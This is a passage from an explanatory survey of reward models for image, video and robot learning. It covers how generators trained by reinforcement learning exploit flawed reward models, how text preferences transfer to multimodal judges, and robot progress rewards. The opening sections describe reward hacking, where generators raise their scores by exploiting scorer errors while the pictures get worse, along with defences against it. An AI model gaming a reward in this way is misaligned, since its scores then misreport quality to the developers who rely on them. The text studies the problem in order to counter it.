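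The clearest video example above is the direct adaptation of Diffusion-DPO, which improved the scores for looks and motion but produced clips that followed their prompts less closely. OmniNFT's training reward included a measure of how well sound and picture are synchronised, and it scored best on that measure, but people preferred the clips from the VA-Judger version. A reward that only penalises faulty movement could also teach a generator to make nearly still clips.

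### How scores and quality come apart

The most direct way to study reward hacking would be to save copies of a generator throughout training and have people compare their pictures, to see when people's preferences stop following the score. Hong and colleagues came close to this, but tracked eight automatic scores instead of human judgements. During training on HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of object placement and prompt match fell. The scores themselves began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector instead raised detection scores and lowered the aesthetic ones. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

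These curves show that the scorers disagree, but not which of them is right. Hong and colleagues tested reward models against human labels, using 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible distortions. They checked which picture each model scored higher. HPS was right 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and a common aesthetic score was right only 42% of the time. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs. A generator trained on these rewards therefore loses little or no reward for distortions such as an extra limb.

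Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the images that the trained models generated from WISE's world-knowledge prompts. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Higher scores are better. ArtifactReward, described below, is their proposed remedy.

| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
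| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. But when the researchers trained the smaller version, with 1 billion parameters, on the same reward, its realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Xue and colleagues found a similar contrast. Training on HPS raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, from 42% to 52%, but lowered that of the much stronger FLUX from 66% to 56%. This may be because a weak generator has many faults that any reasonable reward helps to correct, while a strong one can raise its score mostly by exploiting the reward model's errors. If so, a reward model that improves one generator may make its successor worse.

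### Penalties for drift

The usual defence is a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the trained model and the starting model predict.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without this penalty. In the table, the reward reached is a percentage for layout and written text, and a PickScore for preference. Neither DeQA, which measures image quality, nor ImageReward was part of the training reward.

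| Training reward | Penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object layout (GenEval) | No | 95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object layout (GenEval) | Yes | 95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | No | 93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | Yes | 92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.4 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.3 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

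For layout and text, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced reward. However, training took longer, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. Both quality measures are automatic, but the differences are large and consistent across the two.

Xue and colleagues found that leaving out the penalty made little difference to DanceGRPO's performance, so they omit it by default. The PickScore rows suggest how both teams could be right. In the run without the penalty, the scores for single pictures barely changed, but variety collapsed. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore conclude that the penalty is unnecessary.

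Stopping training early limits drift and takes less computation than the penalty, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not remove the causes of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty achieves more than stopping early, because a policy trained with it can eventually reach the same high reward as one trained without it while keeping its image quality.

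### Combining and changing the rewards

Another defence is to train on several rewards, so that a picture can't score well by exploiting just one. The rewards often use different scales, so DanceGRPO converts each one into advantages before adding them up. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS and CLIP scores together, its GenEval accuracy rose to 69%, whereas training on HPS alone lowered it to 56%. The HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.343, less than the 0.372 reached with HPS alone, but some of that extra gain was probably not a real improvement.

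Combining rewards can't correct an error they all share. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, adding the object detector to HPS improved realism, but the pictures were still oversaturated and contained distorted objects, because neither reward reliably penalises distortions. ArtifactReward uses an existing VLM to check for these distortions. Its score is the probability that the VLM answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward picked the undistorted picture in 80% of pairs, and adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66. Aesthetics fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which may partly reflect less exaggerated colours.

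GRPO can magnify small errors in the reward. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302. The differences may be meaningless, but dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, as large as if the pictures differed greatly in quality. Pref-GRPO therefore bases the reward on pairwise comparisons within the group. Wang and colleagues used it with UnifiedReward-Flex to train FLUX and the video generator Wan2.1, and both improved. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the comparisons, because using UnifiedReward-Flex also changed the judge.

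Finally, developers can update the reward as the generator changes. A reward model is most reliable on images like those it was trained on, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends collecting preference pairs from models close to the one in training. But new human labels are expensive, so *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) instead uses an adversarial reward, a reward model trained against the generator so that it can adapt to new ways of exploiting it. The method reached a win rate of 70% on image quality when it started from PickScore, but some of PickScore's bias remained.

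Better labels may also help before training starts. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes SoliReward, whose developers attribute much of the problem in video to annotators who disagree about the same pair. Reward models trained on such labels tend to learn superficial shortcuts, which a generator can then exploit.

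## Whether preferences learned from text hold for images and video

There are far more comparisons of text than of images or video. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) had access to a text dataset with more than 340,000 preference pairs, but only about 83,000 pairs of answers about images. If a judge could learn from text what makes an answer good and apply this to images, developers would need far fewer visual labels.

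There is some reason to expect preferences learned from text to hold for images and video. A vision-language model (VLM) usually has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the words. Training on text changes the language model, so it may also change how the VLM judges pictures.

Researchers have made three claims about how preferences learned from text transfer to images and video. The strongest is that a judge trained only on text works on images without further training. A weaker claim is that training on text first reduces the number of visual labels a judge needs. The third is that training one judge on several modalities makes it better at each. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a judge that does well after training on text and 20,000 visual labels supports the weaker claim but not the strongest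 one.

### Judges trained only on text

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-Judge*, tested the boldest claim by training VLMs to judge with about 1,000 text examples and no images. They took the idea from multilingual language models, where training on a task in one language often improves performance in others. The method has four steps:

1. JudgeLRM, a language model trained to evaluate text, writes out its reasoning about answers from an existing dataset and then scores them.
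2. The researchers discard evaluations whose scores don't match those GPT-4o had given. They also favour long reasoning, which they take as a sign of a difficult case.
3. They vary the format, so that some examples score one answer and others compare two.
4. A VLM learns to reproduce the reasoning and the scores. When tested, it also receives images or video.

The table shows the scores of two VLMs, in per cent, before and after this training. The first row is from VL-RewardBench, and the other three are from GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences over generated and edited images and videos.

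| What is judged | Qwen2.5-VL, before | After | Qwen2.5-Omni, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 36.3 | 48.6 | 23.5 | 48.0 |
| Generated images | 31.9 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 38.2 |
| Edited images | 38.6 | 47.4 | 31.9 | 46.7 |
| Generated video | 37.6 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 37.1 |

Seven of the eight results improved, some of them by a lot. But on VL-RewardBench, choosing at random would give 50%, so both trained judges were still slightly worse than guessing. The untrained models were so far below 50% that something other than poor eyesight must have been wrong, such as a habit of preferring fluent but false answers. Text training may have mostly corrected such habits. (GenAI-Bench includes ties, so 50% is not the chance level there.)

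As Ko and colleagues added more text examples, the judge got better at evaluating text but worse at evaluating images, apparently because it lost some of its ability to use visual input. They also trained a version on 1,000 examples with images, which scored only 43.8% on VL-RewardBench. But these examples had not gone through the same check against GPT-4o's scores, so the comparison is better evidence about the quality of the labels than about their modality.

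### Merging a text reward model into a VLM

A developer can also combine two finished models without training either of them further. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, started with a VLM and a text reward model that both descend from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Because of this shared origin, each weight in the language part of one model has a counterpart in the other. The simplest way to merge them is a weighted average:

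θ(merged) = λ · θ(VLM) + (1 − λ) · θ(reward model)

Here θ stands for the weights and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A method called task arithmetic instead adds up the changes that each model's training made to the original weights θ₀. In its standard form, this is

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ · [θ(VLM) − θ₀] + λ · [θ(reward model) − θ₀]

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model, and is now 0.56 in the VLM and 0.47 in the reward model. The changes are 0.06 and −0.03, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.53. The merged model keeps the VLM's vision encoder and the reward model's final layer, which produces the score. The two sets of changes can interfere with each other, so a refinement called DARE drops a random fraction p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate.

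| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall (%) |
|---|---|
| Text reward model, without the image | 38.9 |
| VLM | 42.9 |
| Text reward model reading the VLM's description of the image | 43.8 |
| Merged by weighted average | 51.0 |
| Merged by task arithmetic with DARE | 59.7 |
| The same merged model, without the image | 44.5 |

The last two rows matter because a reward model can often pick the better answer from its wording alone. Here, accuracy fell by 15 points when the researchers removed the image, so the merged model must have been using it. But the image didn't always help. When the merged model chose the best of eight answers to university-level questions, 30.3% of its choices were correct with the image and 32.1% without it.

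This is better evidence for the boldest claim than Flex-Judge provides, since the merged model clearly beats chance. But the method did need a few visual labels, because Li and colleagues chose λ and p using 400 pairs from RLAIF-V. These pairs concern hallucination, which is also the largest category in VL-RewardBench and the one where merging helped most. Reward models trained on visual preferences still score much higher, at over 70% compared with 59.7%.

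### Using text to save visual labels

RoVRM, the reward model that Wang, Gan and colleagues built, learns from text first and from images later. The researchers distinguish two obstacles to transfer. Questions about images differ from ordinary text requests in what they ask and in how answers go wrong, and the input is also in a different form. They therefore inserted a stage that changes the task but keeps everything in text:

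1. The reward model trains on ordinary text comparisons.
2. It trains on comparisons of answers about images, with each image replaced by a written caption.
3. It trains on comparisons of answers about images, this time with the images themselves.

Wang and colleagues also select the data for the first two stages. For each example, they calculate a gradient, which describes how training on it would change the reward model's weights. They keep the text examples whose gradients are closest to those of the captioned examples, and the captioned examples whose gradients are closest to those of the visual ones. Using 20,000 selected text pairs worked better than using 40,000.

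They then had reward models pick the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. The table shows GPT-4's helpfulness scores for the chosen answers on the LLaVA-Bench benchmark. The last column gives the percentage hallucination rate on another benchmark, AMBER.

| Reward model's training | Helpfulness | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 66.7 | 37.1 |
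| Images only | 73.6 | 29.0 |
| Captions, then images | 71.3 | 26.7 |
| Text, then images | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| Text, captions, then images | 82.0 | 23.9 |

Two people also compared the chosen answers without relying on GPT-4. They preferred RoVRM's choice in 60 comparisons and the image-only reward model's choice in 35, and they judged 64 to be ties.

The most direct evidence that text preferences reduce the need for visual labels comes from experiments that vary the amount of visual data. After training on text, RoVRM needed only 5,000 visual pairs to perform about as well as a reward model trained on 83,000 visual pairs alone. With no visual pairs it did worse, especially when the researchers used it for reinforcement learning, which suggests that text preferences can't fully replace visual ones. The same sequence of training stages also helped DPO, lowering LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate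 on AMBER to 17.6%, compared with 22.2% for ordinary DPO.

### Scaling up the text stage

*MSRL* (2026), by a team that overlaps with RoVRM's, follows the same route with much more text and a generative judge. Wang and colleagues train the judge as follows:

1. It imitates 40,000 written evaluations of text answers, which teach it the format. It then practises on 400,000 text comparisons with GRPO. It earns one point for using the right format and one for picking the preferred answer. The vision encoder stays frozen.
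2. It practises on 20,000 visual comparisons in which captions by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. It earns an extra 0.2 points for recognising the type of task, such as judging a generated image. Some of the earlier text examples stay in the mix so that it doesn't forget them.
3. The caption-trained judge writes several evaluations of each example. The researchers discard those that disagree with the majority verdict and keep the one the judge is most confident about. The judge then learns to produce the caption and this evaluation from the image itself.
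4. It practises on 20,000 comparisons with the actual images and videos.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same VLM, InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters, on the visual comparisons alone. The VLM scored 52.7% on VL-RewardBench without any of this training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average is over the three categories.

| Training | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
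|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparisons only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full method | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the captioned comparisons | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without learning from its own evaluations | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the final visual stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Removing the text stage lowered the score by 7.1 points, more than removing any other part. But the version without it was also not trained on the 40,000 written evaluations, so it started reinforcement learning without having learned the format. Some of the drop may come from losing that warm-up rather than the 400,000 comparisons. Testing a version with the warm-up but without the comparisons would separate the two effects.

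None of the versions in the table learned from text comparisons only, so the experiment can't show that preferences transfer from text alone. The version without the final stage reached 72.6%, higher than the 66.6% from visual training, but it had already been trained on 20,000 captioned comparisons whose labels came from judgements of real images and videos. It had also been trained to describe and evaluate the images.

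MSRL supports the claim that training on text preferences reduces the need for visual labels, with a stronger VLM than RoVRM used. Wang and colleagues report large improvements even with 5,000 comparisons in the final stage. The full method also scored higher than visual training alone at judging generated images (75.7% vs. 70.2%) and answers about video (85.5% vs. 80.6%).

For generated video, the gain was 13.1 points on GenAI-Bench but only 1.9 on VideoGen-RewardBench. The larger gain is hard to trust because the VLM trained on visual comparisons alone scored 68.3% on GenAI-Bench, while a version half its size scored 75.9%. The researchers tested what happened when they removed individual stages only on answers about images, so it is unclear how much the text stage contributed to judging video.

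### A harder test with video

VURB, a benchmark from *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, seems to contradict these results. It has 2,100 pairs of answers to questions about videos up to an hour long. Each pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer. Both include long written reasoning and are similar in length, so length is little help in telling which is correct. Flex-Judge scored 37.3%. LLaVA-Critic-R1 and R1-Reward, which learned from preferences about images, scored 47.9% and 49.8%. The paper concludes that training on text or images cannot fully transfer to judging video.

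These scores look worse than guessing, but the chance level on VURB is not always 50%. Pairwise judges see each pair eight times, with the order shuffled at random, and get a point only if they pick the correct answer more often than the wrong one. A four–four split counts as wrong. A judge that flips a coin every time would split its votes evenly on 70 of every 256 pairs, and would win half of the rest:

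P(point) = ½ × (1 − 70/256) = 36.3%

A judge that always picks the first answer would get the same score on average, because the order is random. A judge that picks at random but sticks to its choice would score 50%. The table gives the paper's results, in per cent, for different numbers of votes, with the coin-flip score calculated in the same way.

| Judge | 2 votes | 4 votes | 6 votes | 8 votes |
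|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25.0 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Flex-Judge | 26.2 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 34.8 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| R1-Reward | 34.3 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 49.8 |

Flex-Judge scores within two points of chance throughout. It also had the strongest order bias of any judge tested, choosing one position about 73% of the time, so the content of the answers had little effect on its choices. This is strong evidence against using a judge trained on 1,000 text examples for long answers about video. The other two judges have some skill, although each often gives contradictory verdicts. The benchmark's results don't include the older VLM that Flex-Judge started from, so the training may still have improved that VLM.

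The conclusion about images is weaker. Skywork-VL-Reward, which learned from preferences about answers to image questions, scored 58.9%. It is a pointwise judge, so order can't affect it and its chance level is 50%. Qwen3-VL, a much larger general model with 32 billion parameters, scored 54.5%.

The paper's training experiments also show that image preferences help. The researchers built VUP-35K, which contains 35,000 video preference pairs, by having two versions of Qwen3-VL answer questions with known answers. They labelled correct responses as preferred and wrong ones as rejected. They trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on these pairs, then trained both again with 210,000 image pairs added.

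| Training | Discriminative, all videos | Discriminative, long videos | Generative, all videos | Generative, long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting VLM) | 52.4 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |
| Video pairs only | 62.5 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Video and image pairs | 63.8 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 61.8 |

Training on video pairs alone made both models worse at judging answers about long videos. Adding image pairs more than reversed the loss. Image labels therefore complement video labels but don't replace them. On another benchmark in the same paper, VideoRewardBench, LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained on image preferences, scored 63.0%, compared with 57.6% for the VLM it started from.

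### Training one judge on several modalities

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, combined existing datasets into about 236,000 examples covering answers about images, answers about video, generated images and generated video. They trained a VLM on all of these to produce UnifiedReward, and also trained the same VLM on each kind of data separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

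| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about video | Generated images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Answers about images | 47.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Answers about video | 40.2 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Generated images | 41.0 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Generated video | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| The matching kind only, with extra training steps | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
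| All four (UnifiedReward) | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

Training on any one kind of data improved every kind of judging, and training on all of them together helped most. But in the first column, every judge trained on a single kind of data scored below 50%, so much of their improvement may again come from correcting systematic errors.

Wang and colleagues gave the single-task judges as many training steps as UnifiedReward, to check whether its advantage came only from longer training. But the single-task judges repeated the same examples while UnifiedReward kept seeing new ones, so the large gap that remained could come from the other modalities or just from more varied data. A fairer test would give the single-task judges as many different examples as UnifiedReward, all from their own task.

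Another of their experiments shows that joint training can also reduce accuracy. They kept the data for generated video at 10,000 examples and raised each of the other three kinds from 10,000 to 30,000. Accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while accuracy on the other three rose. When generated video also had 30,000 examples, its accuracy rose to 72.9%.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, included text-only comparisons, which UnifiedReward's data lacks. They trained versions of one model on different parts of their data and tested them on their own benchmark. Each pair in the benchmark comes with a written criterion, and three people label which output meets it better or whether the two tie. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ties included.

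| Training data | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about video | Generated images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 51.9 | 61.0 | 47.4 | 39.7 |
| Text answers | 74.3 | 54.7 | 66.4 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| Answers about images | 74.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 41.5 | 48.8 |
| Generated images and video | 52.3 | 45.8 | 51.5 | 58.9 | 64.8 |
| Everything | 75.3 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 58.4 | 64.1 |

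The first row isn't fully comparable with the others, because the untrained model had to declare ties itself, whereas each trained version output scores and used the tie threshold that suited it best. Comparisons among the trained versions are safer. The difference in how ties were handled probably explains why training on text alone raised accuracy on generated sound, a task not in the table, from 21.9% to 56.0%.

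Those results suggest that whether the judge evaluates written answers or generated media matters more than the modality. For judging answers about video, text comparisons were almost as useful as comparisons of answers about images, even though there were fewer than half as many text comparisons. For judging generated images and video, text comparisons were much less useful than comparisons of generated media. Training only on comparisons of generated media gave the worst results on all three kinds of written answer.

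In Jin and colleagues' experiment, joint training improved little on the best specialist. It gained at most about two points on written answers and lost slightly less than one point on generated media. Its main benefit is giving developers one judge for everything. The much larger gains reported for UnifiedReward may depend on its weaker starting model or its smaller single-task datasets.

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested joint training by leaving out one modality at a time. Their 41,000 training pairs are written answers about images, video and audio, labelled by two AI models instead of people.

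| Training data | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Images, video and audio | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Without video | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Without images | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Audio only | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |

Removing a modality lowered accuracy on the remaining ones by 0.7 to 2.8 points, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence that the modalities support each other. But it also removed 30% to 40% of the training pairs, which they did not replace, so the drop may come from having less data. More surprisingly, the judge gained 8.9 points on answers about video without any video training, and 7.7 points from training on audio alone. Either the principles of judging answers transfer very well, or this test depends little on what happens in the video. The audio test was easy, because the researchers made it by reading text requests aloud with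 a speech synthesiser.

### Which judgements carry over

Text training seems to carry over best to judgements of helpfulness. In MSRL, the text stage added 12.7 points on general requests, compared with 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. In RoVRM's best-of-eight results, text similarly added 10.7 points for helpfulness but cut the hallucination rate by only 2.8 points. But when Wang, Gan and colleagues used RoVRM for reinforcement learning, the text stage cut hallucinations by 11.6 points, so text can also help a judge detect false statements about a picture. Many such statements conflict with common sense or with the rest of the answer, and a judge can learn to detect these conflicts from text.

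The ability to judge reasoning also carries over, at least for questions about still images. Flex-Judge's training raised accuracy in VL-RewardBench's reasoning category from 48.2% to 62.9%, and this was the only category where the judge beat chance. Ko and colleagues found that writing the reasoning before the verdict was essential. When they trained the judge on the same examples with the verdict first, its overall accuracy was 39.3% instead of 48.6%. However, Flex-Judge scored only 32.6% on VURB's video reasoning questions, where a judge must also check whether the reasoning describes the video correctly.

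Safety judgements appear to transfer well, but the evidence is less clean. On the safety pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, MSRL scored 96.4%, compared with 84.3% for training on visual comparisons alone. On questions about what an image shows, it gained only 1.3 points. LLaVA-Critic-72B's image training raised its accuracy on VideoRewardBench's safety pairs from 73.5% to 88.0%, while its accuracy on knowledge questions fell by 3.8 points. A plausible reason is that whether an answer gives dangerous advice often depends on its words. But Li, Fan and colleagues found that answer length can also sway safety scores on Multimodal RewardBench, and MSRL's results don't rule out this effect.

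A judge can't rely on answer length when choosing the safer of two generated pictures. On MJ-Bench, with ties excluded, Flex-Judge picked the safer picture 66.9% of the time, while ImageReward, PickScore and a version of HPSv2 did so 39% to 42% of the time. Those three models were trained on labels that mostly reflect appearance and match to the prompt. GPT-4o got every pair right, so much of this ability may come from a VLM's general training rather than from text preferences.

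The ranking is reversed for visual detail. The same version of HPSv2 picked the picture that better matched its prompt 70.1% of the time, compared with 59.1% for Flex-Judge, and was also slightly better at spotting distorted images. Comparisons of text contain no examples of a misshapen hand or an object in the wrong place. A VLM may recognise these faults from its earlier training, but it can't learn from text how much people mind them.

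The same should apply even more to motion. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the text-trained judge trailed the one trained on generated media by 20.9 points on generated video and 13.5 points on generated images. In Wang, Zang and colleagues' experiment, training on answers about images added 8.6 points on generated images but only 2.3 on generated video. Both tests use overall preferences, so they don't separate motion from appearance or prompt match. A direct test would compare a text-trained judge with its starting model on VideoGen-RewardBench's separate motion labels. The result would also matter for robots, because a judge of robot behaviour mostly evaluates movement.

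## Reward models for robot behaviour

A reward model for robots takes an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and a recording of a robot's attempt to carry it out. Most models use video from one camera. Some accept two or three views, and a few also take the robot's joint positions, its planned next action or a picture of the goal. A generated clip usually needs only one score, but a robot in training may need one at every moment, before the outcome is known.

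An output of 0.7 can mean different things in two different reward models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods into five families by the question each is used to answer.

| Family | Question | Typical output | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | A grade for the whole attempt, or a running probability of failure | 12 |
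| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | A progress score between 0 and 1 at each moment | 29 |
| Relative | Which attempt, moment or action is better? | A preference, or a signed change between two moments | 23 |
| Temporal value | How much time or reward is still to come? | Seconds to completion, or expected return | 26 |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Separate outputs for progress, success and preference | 24 |

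Expected return is the total reward the robot can still expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less, and it depends on the policy that controls the robot. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, a progress score should fall to zero, and a comparison of the moments before and after should favour the earlier one. But the expected return may hardly change if the policy nearly always picks the cup up again. A developer who treats one of these outputs as another will therefore reward the wrong thing, even if the model is accurate.

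### Why elapsed time misleads

Most shared robot recordings are successful demonstrations, and nobody has marked how much of the task is complete in each frame. The cheapest substitute is the clock. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the label

p = t/T

This is reasonable for a smooth demonstration, in which later frames are closer to the goal. It fails when progress stops or reverses. For example, a robot that has to place an object on a shelf might do so at second 5 of a 10-second recording, then drop it at second 8.

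| Second | Event | Time label | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The object is in place | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | The robot drops it | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | The recording ends | 1.0 | 0 |

The label is too low when the task is complete and too high after the robot has undone it.

Developers generally use time labels only for successful demonstrations, so they would rarely give these labels to this recording. The problem arises when a model trained only on successes scores a failed attempt. Its training data contains no examples of movement without progress, so it can lower its loss by estimating how late in a video each frame looks. Its score then keeps rising during the failed attempt. Reward models that judge an answer about an image by the answer's wording use a similar shortcut.

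A common test, value-order correlation (VOC), hides the problem. It measures how closely a model's progress scores follow elapsed time in recordings of successful attempts, with 1 as the best result. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a clock, which ignores the video, scores 1.

### Making failures out of successes

One remedy is to turn successful recordings into artificial failures, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) do in *ReWiND*. They use a small set of demonstrations to train both a reward model and a policy. The robot can then practise a new variation of a task from its instruction alone, with the reward model scoring its attempts. They report that the reward model did up to 2.4 times as well as earlier ones on measures of generalisation, and that practice improved a real two-armed robot's policy fivefold.

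ReWiND gets its name from rewinding training videos. A video plays forwards and then backwards, and its progress labels rise and fall accordingly. For example, a 10-second demonstration might play to second 8 and then back to second 4, so its label would rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.4. ReWiND also marks only the first frame's position in the sequence, so the model can't use frame numbers to predict progress.

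A reward model can learn from rewound videos that progress sometimes decreases, but these videos show it decreasing in an unusual way. When a video of a robot placing a cup is played backwards, the gripper returns, closes around the cup and carries it away. When a real robot drops a cup, the cup leaves the gripper instantly and may roll off or break. A model trained on rewound videos could therefore learn to recognise reversed motion without learning to recognise a drop.

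In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure in two other ways. Their model, RoboReward, grades a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose five grades after an experiment with simulated robots, in which policies learned faster from predictions of progress than from predictions of success or failure alone. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to assign consistently.

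Their first method keeps the video and changes the instruction:

1. A VLM describes a successful video in detail.
2. A language model proposes instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none.
3. A VLM checks each new instruction and grade against the video and rejects those that don't fit.

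The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so that the robot appears to stop early. The researchers added attempts from RoboArena, a collection in which people scored real policies, and ended up with 45,072 training examples. Their benchmark has 2,831 more, each checked by a person, from 14 kinds of robot. The measure is the mean absolute error:

error = average of |predicted grade − correct grade|

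In results from January 2026, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67 of a grade. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. Errors varied greatly between robots, and RoboReward's error reached 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

The researchers then retrained the smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, on less data.

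| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures are necessary for a general reward model, but the table supports a narrower claim. Outside RoboArena, every failure in the benchmark comes from the same two methods, so a model trained on such failures has an obvious advantage. On RoboArena, where the failures were natural, training on artificial failures made no difference. It may still help with robots for which no natural failures are available, but this benchmark can't show that.

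A reward model trained on changed instructions learns to detect when the robot did a different task, but not when it nearly did the right one, such as putting the right object in the wrong basket. Liang, Lin and colleagues add that artificial failures contain few subtle errors of quality and safety, and cite a study by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly.

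### Learning from comparisons of whole attempts

Natural robot failures are plentiful but hard to label. When a robot fumbles with a towel for 20 seconds, it is hard to say whether it is 30% or 50% done at each moment, but much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn from failures without progress labels.

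Their dataset, RBM-1M, has more than a million recordings from 21 embodiments (particular robot bodies, with their arms, grippers and cameras). It combines successful demonstrations, simulations, videos of people and failed attempts. The reward model, Robometer, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters and three added outputs, which it learns together:

loss = comparison loss + progress loss + success loss

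The progress output assigns a probability to each of ten levels of completion, and the progress score is the probability-weighted average of those levels. Its targets for successful demonstrations are still time labels. The success output learns to identify when the task is complete. The comparison output takes both recordings together and produces one number, which replaces the difference between two separate scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. Every recording is reduced to eight frames, so the model cannot use length to judge which recording is better.

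The training pairs come in three kinds:

- Two attempts at the same task end differently, and the more successful one wins.
- Two recordings show different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction wins. The other gets a progress label of zero throughout.
- One recording runs forwards and the other is a rewound version of it. The forward one wins.

Almost none of Robometer's "preference" labels require new human judgements, because they follow from what the researchers already know about the recordings. The labels therefore mostly reflect whether a robot completed its task, and contain little about whether people would find its movements clumsy, slow or alarming.

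The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They used VOC and a measure of ranking, Kendall's τ, which compares the final scores of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The table shows what each part of the training added. The last column gives the average final score of successes minus that of failures.

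| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| An enlarged ReWiND network instead of a VLM | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

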